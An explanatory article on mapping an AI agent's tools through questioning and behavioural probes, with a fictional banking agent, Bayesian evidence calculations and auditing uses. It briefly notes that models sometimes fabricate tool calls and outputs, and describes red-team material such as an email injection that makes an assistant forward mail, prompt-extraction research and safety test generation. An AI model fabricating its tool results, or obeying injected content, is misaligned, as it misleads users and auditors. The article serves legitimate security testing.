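To find out whether `open_dispute` submits a dispute or only drafts one, a tester can ask the agent to open one on a test account and then check the bank's records. This is behavioural probing, inferring tools from how an agent performs tasks rather than from what it says about itself. The task should be hard to complete without the supposed tool. The tester must also be able to check the result without relying on the agent, because models sometimes make up both a tool call and its output.

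### What a correct answer is worth

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the bank's agent really has `search_transactions`. She picks one of ten shops at random, pays there with the test account's card, and asks the agent which of the ten took the latest payment. An agent that can't see the account has a 10% chance of naming the right shop. Assume that an agent with the tool gets it right 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the tool exists:

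odds after = odds before × P(result | tool) / P(result | no tool)

If the odds were even before the test, one correct answer raises them to 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. A second correct answer, about a payment at a newly chosen shop, raises them to 81 to 1, a probability of about 98.8%. A tester who began with more doubt, at odds of 1 to 9, would end at 9 to 1 after the same two answers.

The 81 depends on the two answers being independent. The bank's app might paste the last few transactions into the agent's instructions at the start of every conversation, and the agent could then name the shop without a search tool. Suppose the agent never guesses correctly, and the 10% is instead the chance that the app does this. An agent that got the first answer from its instructions is then certain to get the second one too. The odds after two correct answers are therefore 0.9²/0.1, or about 8 to 1, so the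 second probe has added nothing. A question about a payment from two years ago would have been better, because the app is unlikely to paste that in. Each probe should also start a new conversation, since the agent may otherwise reuse a result it fetched for the previous one.

Some tasks are poor probes because a model can do them without a tool. A strong model can do a good deal of arithmetic in its own text, so a correct multiplication is weak evidence of a calculator tool. Questions about facts that only the tester knows, or that are newer than the model's training data, work better.

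Probes can also clear up entries that questioning left doubtful. To test the low-balance alert, the tester can lower the test account's balance without opening a conversation. If the alert arrives, the app sends it without the agent. For overdraft fees, she can ask about a fee that the bank changed last week. The old fee would suggest that the agent relied on its training, while the new one would suggest a tool that searches the help pages or updated instructions.

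Sometimes a probe reveals a tool that nobody suspected. If the agent correctly gives this morning's exchange rate but the profile lists no currency tool, the profile is probably incomplete, and the interrogator can ask next how the agent got the rate.

### Why a wrong answer is worth less

With the numbers above, a wrong answer would be as informative as a right one, lowering even odds that the agent has the tool to 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. But the 90% holds only if the agent uses the tool whenever it should. An agent may have the tool and not call it, or call it and get an error because the test account lacks permission. In the table, an agent that doesn't use its tool guesses instead.

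| How often the agent uses the tool | Chance of a correct answer with the tool | Odds after a correct answer | Odds after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 60% of the time | 58% | 5.8 to 1 | 1 to 2.1 |
| 30% of the time | 34% | 3.4 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |

Making a question harder to guess strengthens the evidence from a correct answer, but not from a wrong one. If the tester asks for the exact amount of a £37.46 payment instead of asking the agent to pick one shop from ten, the chance of a lucky guess might fall to 0.1%. For an agent that uses the tool 30% of the time, a correct answer then gives odds of about 270 to 1 in favour of it having the tool, but a wrong answer still gives 1 to 1.4. To get more from a wrong answer, the tester would need the agent to use the tool more often, and she has much less control over that than over how hard the answer is to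 guess.

Repeating the question after a failure may not help much either, because an agent that misroutes a certain kind of request will probably do so again. Rewording the task, or using a different task that needs the same tool, is more likely to work.

### Between the question and the tool

Zang and colleagues, who studied extracting data through agents, found two of the reasons why an agent with the right tool can still fail. Someone who sees only the agent's final replies can't see either one.

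An agent may choose a different tool from the one the tester is trying to detect. A customer-support agent with one tool for refund policy and another for product questions may use either when somebody asks about refund rules, or combine results from both. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the refund-policy tool is missing, since the agent may not have used it. A right answer shows that the agent can get the information, but not that it has a refund-policy tool, because the product tool may hold the same rule. To tell the two tools apart, the tester needs a fact that only one of them could supply.

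In the paper's example, a user asks a legal agent for earlier cases about a company's tax dispute. The agent searches for cases with one tool and statutes with another, then writes one reply from both sets of results. The user sees little of this process, so a tester who expected one search tool could read the reply and find no sign of the second.

The other obstacle is that the agent may shorten the request when it writes the arguments. In an example from Zang and colleagues, the agent reduces a detailed description of symptoms to the single search term "headache". If the results don't reflect most of the details, the tester might conclude that the tool accepts only a keyword, when in fact the agent left out the rest.

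Agents also add details that the user didn't give. In the legal example, the first search is for five results, and the second has a jurisdiction argument of "federal".

Parameters are harder to confirm than tools. Suppose the tester suspects that `search_transactions` has a `category` parameter and asks for September's restaurant payments. If the agent returns exactly the right ones, it may have used such a parameter, or it may have fetched the whole month and picked out the restaurants itself. If it returns every payment, it may have ignored a parameter that exists. A much larger account makes a better test, because an agent that quickly finds one restaurant payment among 50,000 transactions probably didn't read them all, so the tool must have some way to narrow the search. That still doesn't show whether it narrows by category, by date or by a free-text query.

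### Probes that change something

Zang and colleagues distinguish tools that return information from action tools, which change something outside the conversation, for example by sending an email or placing an order. To confirm an action tool by its behaviour, a tester has to let the agent use it, and the agent can use it before the tester intends. For example, a tester might ask "Can you open a dispute on my last payment?" only to learn whether the agent is able to, but the agent may reasonably take the question as a request.

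Even an ordinary closing remark can trigger an action. Clerissi and Micucci (2026), in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, describe a chatbot that takes the details of an appointment and asks whether the user needs anything else. When the user says no, it books the appointment through Google Calendar. The user sees only a sentence of confirmation, so an interrogator that answered no could make a real booking and have no other record of it.

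For this reason, testers should run probes in test accounts. They should also supply test addresses, since an email tool on a test account can still write to a real person. If a tester has no safe place to try an action tool, it is better to leave it untested and record it as unconfirmed.

The tester also needs to reset the environment between probes. Clerissi and Micucci plan to set it up afresh for each test, so that one test can't affect another. Without a reset, the bank's agent might refuse a second dispute because the first is still open, and the tester could take the refusal as a sign that the tool doesn't exist. A test account's tools may also differ from a customer's.

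### Exploring without a suspect

The probes so far start from a tool that somebody already suspects. TRACER, a program for exploring chatbots, starts without one and learns from ordinary conversation what the chatbot can do. Its project page, PyPI's *TRACER*, describes the procedure:

1. The program sends a few confusing messages to learn the chatbot's language and its fallback reply, the standard sentence it gives when it doesn't understand.
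2. It holds several conversations, by default three sessions of up to eight turns each. If it gets the fallback reply, a language model rewords the message. If it gets the fallback again, it changes the topic.
3. After each session, the model extracts the functions it has seen, so that later sessions can explore them further.
4. At the end, the model decides whether the chatbot mainly carries out transactions or mainly gives information. It then merges duplicate functions and works out how the rest are related.

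TRACER's default settings allow 24 turns, not counting the confusing messages at the start. That is close to the 20 questions that Agent Interrogator can ask an agent with three capabilities. TRACER persists longer than Agent Interrogator after an unhelpful reply.

The result is a graph of functions and their parameters. For a chatbot that sells pizza, the page gives an example of the graph that the program aims for, which looks roughly like this without its separate entries for prices and opening hours:

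```
provide menu items
  -> order predefined pizza (pizza_type)
  -> order custom pizza (toppings, size)

either pizza order
  -> order drinks (drink_type)
  -> provide order information
```

A flat list of tools doesn't show the order of the steps. The order matters for probing, since a test of the drinks function could fail merely because the tester hasn't ordered a pizza. A chatbot that mainly gives information gets a graph of separate topics, with no required order.

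A function in the graph may not be a tool. Clerissi and Micucci explain that a chatbot of this kind may respond with fixed text or run code that calls an outside service, and "provide opening hours" could be either. The evidence for the parameters is stronger, because these chatbots often ask for a required detail that the user omits. A tester can check whether the bank's agent does this by asking it to dispute a payment without giving a reason. If the agent asks for one, `reason` is probably a required parameter, though the agent's instructions could also have prompted the question. If it doesn't ask, `reason` could still be required, because the agent may have filled one in itself.

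*Automated Exploration of Conversational Agents for the Synthesis of Testing Profiles* (Sotillo del Horno, del Pozzo and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the program, claims in its abstract that the exploration can accurately model a chatbot. The abstract gives no coverage figure, so "accurately" could mean that the program found nearly all the functions or that the ones it found were right.

Clerissi and Micucci have registered a study that should produce more comparable numbers. They plan to run five testing tools, including TRACER, on 45 chatbots. TRACER works with only one of the study's three platforms, so they will run it on about 15 of the chatbots. They will measure the share of each chatbot's user goals, data types and conversational paths that the tests reach. They also plan to record how thoroughly the tests exercise the functions behind the conversation, counting a booking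 for one person and a booking for five as different operations. The published plan has no results yet, but they hypothesise that current techniques can't test these chatbots comprehensively.

Even good results there may not carry over to agents built on language models, because the study covers chatbots whose conversational paths a developer laid out in advance. TRACER uses a chatbot's fixed fallback reply to decide when to reword a message or move on. A language model has no such fixed reply, since it can say that it doesn't understand in many different ways.

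### Learning how a poorly documented tool behaves

Behaviour can reveal things that the agent couldn't report even if it wanted to. If the bank's search covers only the last 90 days and its definition doesn't mention this, the agent has no text to copy the limit from, but a few well-chosen searches would expose it. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, tested how well language models learn such facts by using tools. They built three environments:

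| Environment | The model's task | Information withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Fulfil a simple request, such as finding the area of a polygon, with two to four functions | Function names and documentation; easier versions restore the descriptions or the parameter names |
| Chess | Choose a chess engine to make each move | Which engine is strongest, or which suits each phase of the game |
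| Document search | Answer hard questions with search tools that each cover one subject area | Which area each tool covers |

The ToolObserver method alternates between using tools and revising their descriptions. One model attempts tasks with whatever tool descriptions it has, if any. A second model, the editor, reads the record of calls, results and errors and rewrites the descriptions, and then the first model tries again. For chess and document search, the editor works on training tasks and receives the outcome of each attempt. It revises the descriptions in batches and keeps the rules that recur across batches. For function calling, the editor works on a single task without the correct answer and stops when it has no more changes to make.

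The method worked best on ordinary functions. When the models had real descriptions but no parameter information, they solved nothing at first because they kept calling functions without arguments. After learning, accuracy reached 0.86, compared with 0.95 with complete documentation. In the hardest version, with neither names nor documentation, GPT-5 reached 0.80. An earlier method that tries out each tool separately reached 0.44 and used about 7.5 times as many tokens.

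The other two environments were harder, as GPT-5's results show:

| Measure | Without documentation | After learning | With true documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best engine chosen, engines for different phases | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Best engine chosen, engines of different strength | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Questions answered, subject searches only | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Questions answered, subject searches and a full search | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

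A function that rejects a call usually reveals something about what it needs. A weak chess engine, however, accepts the same input as a strong one and returns a legal move, so the difference appears only over a whole game. After learning, GPT-5 chose the strongest of three engines less than a third of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Its playing rating still rose from 1572 to 1756, and Hallinan and colleagues point out that a middling engine is good enough against a weak opponent. A tester may therefore notice wrong parameters quickly but take a long time to notice that a search tool returns poor results.

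The learned descriptions could be useful without closely matching the originals. In the hardest function-calling version, GPT-5's descriptions had a similarity of 0.44 to the originals. The earlier method's descriptions scored higher, at 0.51, but led to far fewer correct calls. A tester who learns how a tool behaves may therefore end up with a good working description that doesn't match the developer's definition.

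These results probably overstate what an outside interrogator could learn, because the learner calls the tools itself. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes an auditor whose access falls between that of the learner and an outside interrogator. The auditor sees the arguments of each tool call and whether the call succeeded, and tries to identify which language model from a known list runs the agent.

| Observer | Chooses the tool and arguments | Sees the arguments | Sees what the tool returns |
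|---|---|---|---|
| Learner in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* | Yes | Yes | Yes, including error messages |
| Auditor in *AgentTrace* | No | Yes | Only success or error, and the kind of error |
| Outside interrogator | No | No | Only what the agent includes in its reply |

If the learner leaves out a required argument, the resulting error message may name it. When the bank's agent makes the same mistake, it will often correct the call and answer without mentioning the error, so the interrogator never sees the message.

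### What an output shows about the return type

Suppose the agent replies that the test account paid £37.46 to a bakery on 3 September, with the reference 88213-K, and the bank's statement confirms every detail. The agent must have received these details from somewhere. If the tester has ruled out the agent's instructions as the source, the details came from one or more tools.

The reply doesn't show what form the data arrived in. The tool may have returned the amount as the number 3746, in pence, or as text with a pound sign. The whole record may have been a structured object or a line from a printed statement. The merchant's name may have come from a second tool that looks up shops. The reply is therefore not enough to justify an entry such as `list[Transaction]`.

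Observed outputs can disprove some return types, though. If the profile lists a single number as the return type of `search_transactions`, and the tester knows that the agent used no other tool, the bakery's name shows that the entry is wrong. Missing details are weaker evidence, because the agent may leave out a field the customer didn't need, and a tool may include the field only in some records. If a fifth of transactions have a category, ten randomly chosen ones will all lack it about 11% of the time.

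The best time to ask about a tool's return format is just after the agent has used the tool, while the result is still in its context. The tester can ask for the fields of a payment whose details she already knows and check the values, although correct values don't guarantee that the field names are real. She should also try a search with no matches, because an empty result or an error may have a different form. Until then, an accurate entry for the bank's search would list amount, merchant, date and reference as observed contents and leave the structure blank.

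## Which tools can questioning not reveal, however long it runs?

Extra cycles, repeated runs and behavioural probes all work by sending the agent a message and seeing what comes back. The table lists seven reasons why a tool may never show up this way, with the remedies that might help and the evidence from inside the system that would show whether the agent has the tool.

| Cause | More cycles | Another account | Behavioural probing | Inside evidence |
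|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition loads only after a search selects it | Yes, on new topics | Rarely | Yes, because a task can trigger the search | All the definitions that the software can search |
| Only certain users, roles or account states get the tool | No | Yes, if it is the right one | Only in an account that has the tool | The server's list for each role, and the access rules in the code |
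| The tool belongs to a sub-agent | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, but not whose tool it is | The sub-agent's configuration |
| The software calls the function without the model | No | No | Only if the effect is visible | Code and logs |
| The software filters the reply | Only if the filter is inconsistent | Sometimes | Often | Configuration, and logs of unfiltered replies |
| The agent has instructions not to disclose its tools | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, for a suspected tool | Configuration |
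| The list changes between runs | Only in a later run | No | Only for current tools | Dated tool lists |

### Tools that load only after a search

An agent with many tools may begin a conversation without most of their definitions. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* gives two reasons for this. The definitions from a typical set of five MCP servers can take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work, and models choose tools less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50. Developers can therefore mark tools as deferred, after which the process works like this:

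1. The developer's software sends Anthropic every definition, including up to 10,000 deferred ones. The model's context contains only a search tool and the tools that aren't deferred.
2. When the model needs another tool, it calls the search tool with a text pattern or a query in plain language.
3. Anthropic's service compares the query with the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments. It returns up to five matches unless the model sets a different limit.
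4. The service adds the matching definitions to the conversation, where the model can also use them in later turns.

Suppose the bank's agent has 60 tools, of which 55 are deferred. When asked what tools it has, it can name only the other five and the search tool. The search tool is then the most informative entry in the profile, because its presence means the list is probably incomplete.

Even if each search returned five new tools, it would take 11 searches to load all 55. The model could use fewer searches, because Anthropic lets it raise the limit on results to 10,000, but it has little reason to fill its context with definitions that no task needs. Questions on new topics may prompt new searches. Tasks are probably better at prompting them, because the agent has to find a tool to complete a task, whereas it can answer a question about its tools from the definitions it has already loaded.

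Anthropic suggests tool search for agents with ten or more tools. Samson's extended agent had at least twelve, so a developer who built it today might well defer loading most of the Gmail tools. His recall figures shouldn't be applied to such an agent.

How much the model can list before a search varies with the provider and the set-up:

| Set-up | What the model has before any search |
|---|---|
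| Anthropic's standard service | The search tool and any tools that aren't deferred |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents | Core built-in tools and a summary of the other available tools |
| OpenAI, single deferred functions | Each function's name and description, but not its parameters |
| OpenAI, deferred groups of functions or MCP servers | The name and description of each group or server |

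With OpenAI's *Tool search*, the bank's agent could truthfully report that it has a group of functions for disputed payments without being able to name `open_dispute`. OpenAI recommends groups and MCP servers over individually deferred functions because they usually save more tokens and OpenAI has mainly trained its models to search them. The recommended arrangement therefore also leaves the model with less to report when questioned.

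The agent's answer can also change during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search*, which covers the Agent SDK, tools stay loaded until the software condenses the messages in which the agent found them, and the agent then has to search for them again. It might describe a tool in the third cycle and omit it in the thirtieth, even though nobody has removed the tool.

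### When the model doesn't know about the search

In some agents, the software selects which tools to give the model before the model reads anything. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes the usual method. The software converts the message and each tool's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives the model a fixed number of tools, the ones whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the message. The model can call one of those or none.

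If the software does this once per message, the number of tools that the model can have seen after *n* messages has a simple limit:

|*Rₖ*(*q₁*) ∪ … ∪ *Rₖ*(*qₙ*)| ≤ *nk*

With *k* = 5, a run of 20 questions can bring up at most 100 tools, so it misses at least 200 if the agent has 300. A larger *k* raises this limit, but similar questions will still bring up many of the same tools. A general question such as "What else can you do?" is a particularly poor choice because it doesn't resemble the description of any tool the interrogator has yet to find.

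*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of search on 47 tasks with more than 300 tools. In one version, the software used the text of the task to select 30 or 60 tools. In another, the model began with only a `retrieve_tools` function and searched for tools itself.

They used exactly the same prompt wording for a model with 30 selected tools as for a model with all of them, and both prompts introduce what follows as "the list of available tools". A model with 30 tools would therefore have no indication that others exist. The description of `retrieve_tools` does mention that there are too many tools to show, and a model given that description could tell an interrogator so.

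| Model | Tasks completed with all tools shown | With 30 selected | With 60 selected | With the model searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 13.5% | 27.7% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 11.3% | 24.8% | 25.5% |

Li, Yang and colleagues think the searches missed tools that a task needs but doesn't mention. For example, to send a message in the benchmark's chat application, the agent may first have to turn on a network accelerator, look up the recipient's ID and lift a block on the contact. A question about messaging could fail to reveal the accelerator for the same reason. That is an inference, because the experiment counted completed tasks, not discovered tools.

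By contrast, Anthropic reports that tool search raised the accuracy of the same model, Claude Opus 4, from 49% to 74% in internal tests. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the search methods differed and *ComplexMCP* deliberately uses tools that depend on each other. For discovery, the main concern is the supporting tools, because an interrogator working through a list of topics has no obvious question that leads to them.

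With Anthropic's service, a single logged request can show which tools were available, because every request must include the definitions of deferred tools. OpenAI also has a version in which the developer's application searches for tools. That application can return tools that were not in the original request, so the auditor needs its tool catalogue or code.

A server's tool list can be incomplete for similar reasons. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, documents a gateway between clients and servers that replaces the full list with one function for searching tools and one for calling them, plus any tools the operator keeps visible. An auditor would have to get the full list from the server behind the gateway. Model Context Protocol's advice for developers also covers agents that connect to a server only when the model needs it. Until then, the agent's software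 may have a short description of the server but no list of its tools.

### Accounts, states and lists that change

If the bank's server offers a refund tool only to staff, the agent that a customer talks to has no definition of it. Neither more questions nor a request for a refund will reveal the tool. To find it, the tester needs a staff account or the access rules.

Under MCP, a tool list can depend on the account in this way. But according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), the July 2026 revision no longer allows lists to vary between connections or change as a side effect of an earlier request on the same connection. *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, describes servers whose lists did change. Some offered only a `login` tool at first and added the user's own tools afterwards, while others added tools once they had detected the type of software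 project. Testers will presumably still meet servers like these for some time.

The agent's own software can also choose tools according to the state of an account or project. OpenAI suggests this as one use for a tool search run by the developer's application. Suppose the bank adds `reopen_dispute` only for customers who have a closed dispute. Questioning the agent from a test account without one will never reveal the tool. With four roles and five such yes-or-no conditions, there are 4 × 2⁵ = 128 types of account. Asking 20 questions on each would take 2,560 questions, while someone with the code could read the conditions directly.

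Questioning also can't reveal tools added later, so a tool that the bank adds on Tuesday can't appear in Monday's profile. After a change, the agent's list can differ from the server's for a while. The July revision lets clients keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), which is five minutes in an example in the specification. A server can notify clients when the list changes, but according to a complaint in the Cursor thread, one client ignored these notices until the user restarted the session.

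An auditor who compares a profile with the server's current list could count a tool as missed when the agent didn't have it yet. The auditor should instead use the list that the agent's software held during the run, and check that this list is complete, because MCP servers can send a long list in several pages.

### Tools that belong to another agent

OpenAI's *Using tools* suggests making a specialist agent available as a tool when a manager agent should stay in control of the reply to the user. The bank's main agent might have a tool called `ask_mortgage_specialist`, and the specialist behind it might have ten tools of its own. The main agent has the definition of `ask_mortgage_specialist` but not of the specialist's ten tools.

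If the interrogator asks what the specialist can do, the main agent may either relay the question to the specialist and report the answer or guess from the specialist's name, and the two replies could look the same.

Agent Interrogator doesn't question the specialists, a gap that *Interrogators* acknowledges. If it did, a main agent and three specialists, each with three capabilities, could take 4 × 20 = 80 questions at a cap of 5. It would also need to record which agents it had already questioned, or it would alternate indefinitely between two agents that can call each other.

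The main agent relays each question to a specialist and each answer back, and it can shorten either. If a specialist names 90% of its tools and the main agent passes on 90% of those, the tester learns of 81%. If that specialist has a specialist of its own, with the same losses at each step, the tester learns of about 73% of the tools at the third level.

A probe can show that the system has access to mortgage records, but not which agent has the tool. The specialist's configuration would show which one does. If another company runs the specialist, even the bank may not have its configuration.

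### Functions the model never calls

The software around the model can run functions without the model calling them. The bank's software might check every message for signs of fraud and freeze the customer's card if it finds them. Such a function isn't strictly a tool, for the same reason that the low-balance alert isn't one. But an auditor who wants to know what a conversation can do to a customer's account would want the map to include it.

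The model has no definition of the fraud check, so questioning it can't reveal the function, whichever account the tester uses. A probe works only if the function does something the tester can observe, such as freezing the card on a test account. A check that silently adds a note to the customer's file would leave no trace in the conversation. The server's tool list may not include such a function either, so the auditor has to look in the code or the logs.

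### Filtered replies and instructions not to disclose

A filter creates a different problem, because the model may describe a tool perfectly well before the software removes the description. Li and colleagues, who developed ExtraHerO, write what the user sees as

*y* = *f*(LLM(*x* | *θ*))

where *x* is the user's message, *θ* is the system prompt and *f* is whatever the software does to the model's output. In a simple chatbot, *f* changes nothing. In an agent that operates a phone, *f* might turn the text into taps on the screen, and many different texts would lead to the same tap.

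Their pilot study tested how an earlier extraction method coped with more complex prompts and with less visible output. It used 150 prompts at five levels:

| Level | Approximate length in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A role |
| 2 | 250 | A role, plus an output format or tools |
| 3 | 500 | A role, a format, tools and steps of reasoning |
| 4 | 600 | The same, plus protections |
| 5 | More than 4,000 | Real prompts, which tend to contain all of these |

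Recovery declined gradually across the levels on all five measures of similarity to the real prompt. Length may not be the reason, because the prompts' contents changed along with it. The fifth level also used real prompts instead of ones generated by a language model.

In the test of visible output, the model wrote out its reasoning, tool calls and a final answer, and a script deleted everything except the final answer. Recovery declined here too, especially on measures that compare whole sentences. Both tests measured text similarity, so although they make it plausible that long prompts and filtered replies also hide tools, they don't show how many.

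A strict filter limits how much an agent's replies can reveal, whatever the method of questioning. If the software reduces every reply to one of four standard sentences, each reply carries at most 2 bits of information. Identifying which 12 tools an agent has from a known catalogue of 300 takes about 70 bits, because there are roughly 2⁷⁰ possible selections, so no interrogator can guarantee to do it from the replies in fewer than 35 questions. Testers can also get information that the filter doesn't affect, for example by asking the agent to file a dispute and then finding it in the bank's records.

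If an agent follows an instruction not to discuss its tools, the tester gets the same refusal whether it has two tools or twenty. The tester could try another account, where the agent may have different instructions. Giving the agent a task that calls for a suspected tool, on a test account, may also work, because an agent that won't talk about `open_dispute` may still use it when a customer has a disputed payment. The tester would still need the agent's configuration to get the tool's exact name and parameters.

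### A tool behind an untried condition

Suppose the bank's agent answers every question fully and nothing filters its replies. It could still be either of two versions. Version A has ten tools. Version B has the same ten and an eleventh, `lift_transfer_limit`, which the software loads only after a message containing a certain eight-character code. Without the code, B behaves exactly like A.

If none of the interrogator's questions contains the code, the two versions produce the same transcript. Any method of turning transcripts into profiles will then give both versions the same profile, which will be wrong for one of them. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion, since a transcript that is equally likely from both versions doesn't change the odds between them. This also holds if the agents' replies vary at random, provided both versions give each reply with the same probability.

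An eight-character code made from 26 letters and ten digits has 36⁸ possible values, or about 2.8 trillion. At one message per second, trying them all would take roughly 89,000 years. A million failed attempts would rule out one code in 2.8 million.

A tool that loads only under certain conditions can stay hidden from testers even if nobody meant to hide it. For example, a tool might load only when a customer with a joint account and a mortgage in arrears asks about a payment holiday. A tester could easily never meet all of these conditions at once.

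The tester can still assign low prior odds to a hidden tool, and for most agents probably should, because few developers have a reason to put a tool behind a code. The tester's confidence that there is no such tool then comes from knowledge of developers, and the transcript doesn't add to it.

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed, in work now called automata learning. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) considers a machine with a finite number of internal states that a tester can study only through its inputs and outputs. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, some different machine would give the same results. But if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, some experiment can identify its behaviour.

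A machine that recognises an eight-character code needs at least nine states, one for each number of correct characters so far, from zero to eight. A tester who knew that the machine had no more than eight states could therefore rule out such a code without trying any. If the limit were nine, the tester might still have to try all 2.8 trillion possible codes.

No useful bound is available for an agent built on a language model, because its reply can depend on the whole conversation, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 tokens. Language models also often give different outputs from the same state, unlike Moore's machines.

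Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) instead relies on an oracle for its guarantee. The learner can ask how the machine responds to a particular input, as an interrogator does. It can also submit a complete model of the machine to the oracle, which either confirms it or gives an input on which it is wrong. Using both kinds of question, the learner finds the right model, and the number of questions it needs grows only moderately with the number of states and the length of the oracle's counterexamples.

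Random tests can partly replace the oracle. If a model of the agent correctly predicts its behaviour on 299 randomly chosen messages, the tester can be 95% confident that the model is wrong on less than 1% of messages chosen the same way. That may be good enough for ordinary use, but random messages so rarely contain the right code that the model could pass the test even if it omitted the eleventh tool.

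A person with access to the agent's software comes closest to Angluin's oracle, because they can compare the profile with the code and configuration and name a missing tool. Code that runs `lift_transfer_limit` must exist somewhere, whatever condition makes the tool available. This check is less informative if one of the tools is a command line, such as the Bash tool that Anthropic's Agent SDK always loads at the start. Even a complete list of tools may then reveal little about what the agent can do, because the model can write new commands for that one tool.

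## What is a tool map used for, and is it a flaw to give one away?

An incomplete tool map can still be useful, because finding even one tool that the agent should never have had can justify the work.

### Tools that the agent should not have

The practice banking agent in *Interrogators* has a `get_current_user` function as a deliberate example of excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a page by the security non-profit OWASP, defines the term as a weakness that lets an agent do damage when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output.

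The function only looks up who the customer is, but the model handles the result. If the model passes that identity to the transaction search, someone who gets the model to treat them as another customer may see that customer's payments. It is safer for the bank's software to take the identity from the login and never let the model choose it. Readers of the map need to know about this risk because the function's name sounds harmless.

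OWASP lists too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy as the root causes of excessive agency. A tool map is mainly useful for spotting excess functionality. In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant needs to read a mailbox to summarise it, but the plugin its developer chose can also send messages. An attacker then uses a malicious email to make the model forward sensitive mail to them. A map would show the sending function if the interrogation found it, but in the *Interrogators* tests, the tool for replying to emails was the hardest to find.

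The map can't show what permissions a tool has. A tool meant only for reading data may connect to the database with an account that can also change and delete records, and its definition would look the same as a properly restricted tool's. The map also doesn't show whether a person must approve a deletion before it happens.

### Tests written from a tool list

MLflow, an open-source platform for developing AI applications, has an experimental function that tests an agent in four steps:

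1. It asks the agent to describe its capabilities, tools and limitations, and a language model turns the reply into a structured description.
2. The model writes test cases from that description, seven by default. Each has a goal, a persona for a simulated user and guidelines for how that user behaves.
3. The simulated user holds a conversation of up to ten turns for each case.
4. The function analyses records of the conversations and reports up to 20 issues.

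The developer can also supply records of earlier conversations, from which MLflow can extract the names of the agent's tools. MLflow uses these records only if the agent's own description yields no capabilities. If the bank's agent says only that it can help with account questions, that counts as a capability, and MLflow ignores the records even if they name `open_dispute`. If neither source yields anything, MLflow assumes the agent's only capability is "general conversation" and writes tests for that. The report could then show no issues even though the tests never used the agent's tools.

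*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from Microsoft that starts from the agent's real tool list and a set of risk categories, such as leaking private information. For each category, a model uses this list to work out specific harmful outcomes, such as leaking a password, and then writes several test cases for each outcome. The model is given the earlier cases and must vary the sequence of tool calls or the source of the harm, which can be the user or something the agent reads, such as an email. On agents with tools for areas such as travel and social media, the tool sequences were about twice as diverse as with simpler methods, and the harmful outcomes were 2.5 times as diverse.

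Nobody seems to have tried this with a list that an interrogator reconstructed. A missing tool would probably remove more than its share of the tests, because many risks depend on a combination of tools. Twelve tools make 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, and eleven make 110, so missing one tool in twelve removes a sixth of the two-step sequences that use different tools. It removes a quarter of the three-step sequences that use three different tools.

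Zhou and colleagues describe their method as black-box, but it uses the record of the agent's tool calls to refine failed tests. An outside tester who sees only the agent's replies would not have that record.

### Changes between versions

One use for Agent Interrogator's profiles, according to its PyPI page, is tracking changes between agent versions. If the Gmail agent's March profile includes `gmail_reply_to_email` but its April profile doesn't, the developer may have removed the tool, or the April run may have missed it.

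Chance alone produces many such differences, even if stable identifiers match the entries perfectly. Take an agent with the twelve tools and the detection rates in *Interrogators*, and assume that runs are independent and tools don't affect one another. If nothing about the agent changes, the chance that two single runs give different tool lists is

1 − (0.75² + 0.25²)(0.55² + 0.45²)(0.45² + 0.55²) ≈ 84%

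Combining five runs for each version reduces this to about 13%. A tester monitoring an agent therefore needs several runs per version and should ask the agent directly about any tool that seems to have disappeared.

### Checking a developer's declared list

Suppose the bank gives an auditor a list of eight tools. The auditor runs the interrogator on the agent without showing it the list, because a question that names a tool could lead the agent to claim to have that tool. The resulting profile also has eight entries, six of which match tools on the bank's list.

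| Group | Tools | What the group shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared and found | `search_transactions`, `open_dispute` and four others | The agent describes tools that match the list | That the tools work as declared, or what permissions they have |
| Declared only | `reopen_dispute`, `issue_refund` | Questioning this account didn't reveal them | That the agent lacks them |
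| Found only | `export_statements`, `low_balance_alert` | The profile conflicts with the list | That the developer left out real tools |

The two declared tools that didn't turn up may need other accounts, such as one with a closed dispute or a staff login. Among the extra entries, the alert is a feature of the bank's app, not a tool. `export_statements` could be an invention, a tool the bank added after writing the list, or a tool left over from development. OWASP describes the last case, in which a developer tries a plugin and then replaces it, but the agent can still call the old one.

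The auditor should also check whether one tool appears under two names, such as `issue_refund` in the bank's list and "payment reversal" in the profile, because the mismatch would look like two discrepancies.

If the bank's engineers confirm that `export_statements` is real, the interrogation has found one undeclared tool. It also found six of the eight declared tools, or 75%. If undeclared tools are as easy to find as declared ones, this suggests a total of about 1/0.75 = 1.3 undeclared tools. This is the capture–recapture calculation with the declared list as one of the two catches, and it likewise gives too low a total if undeclared tools are harder to find. A tool that is neither declared nor found doesn't appear in the comparison.

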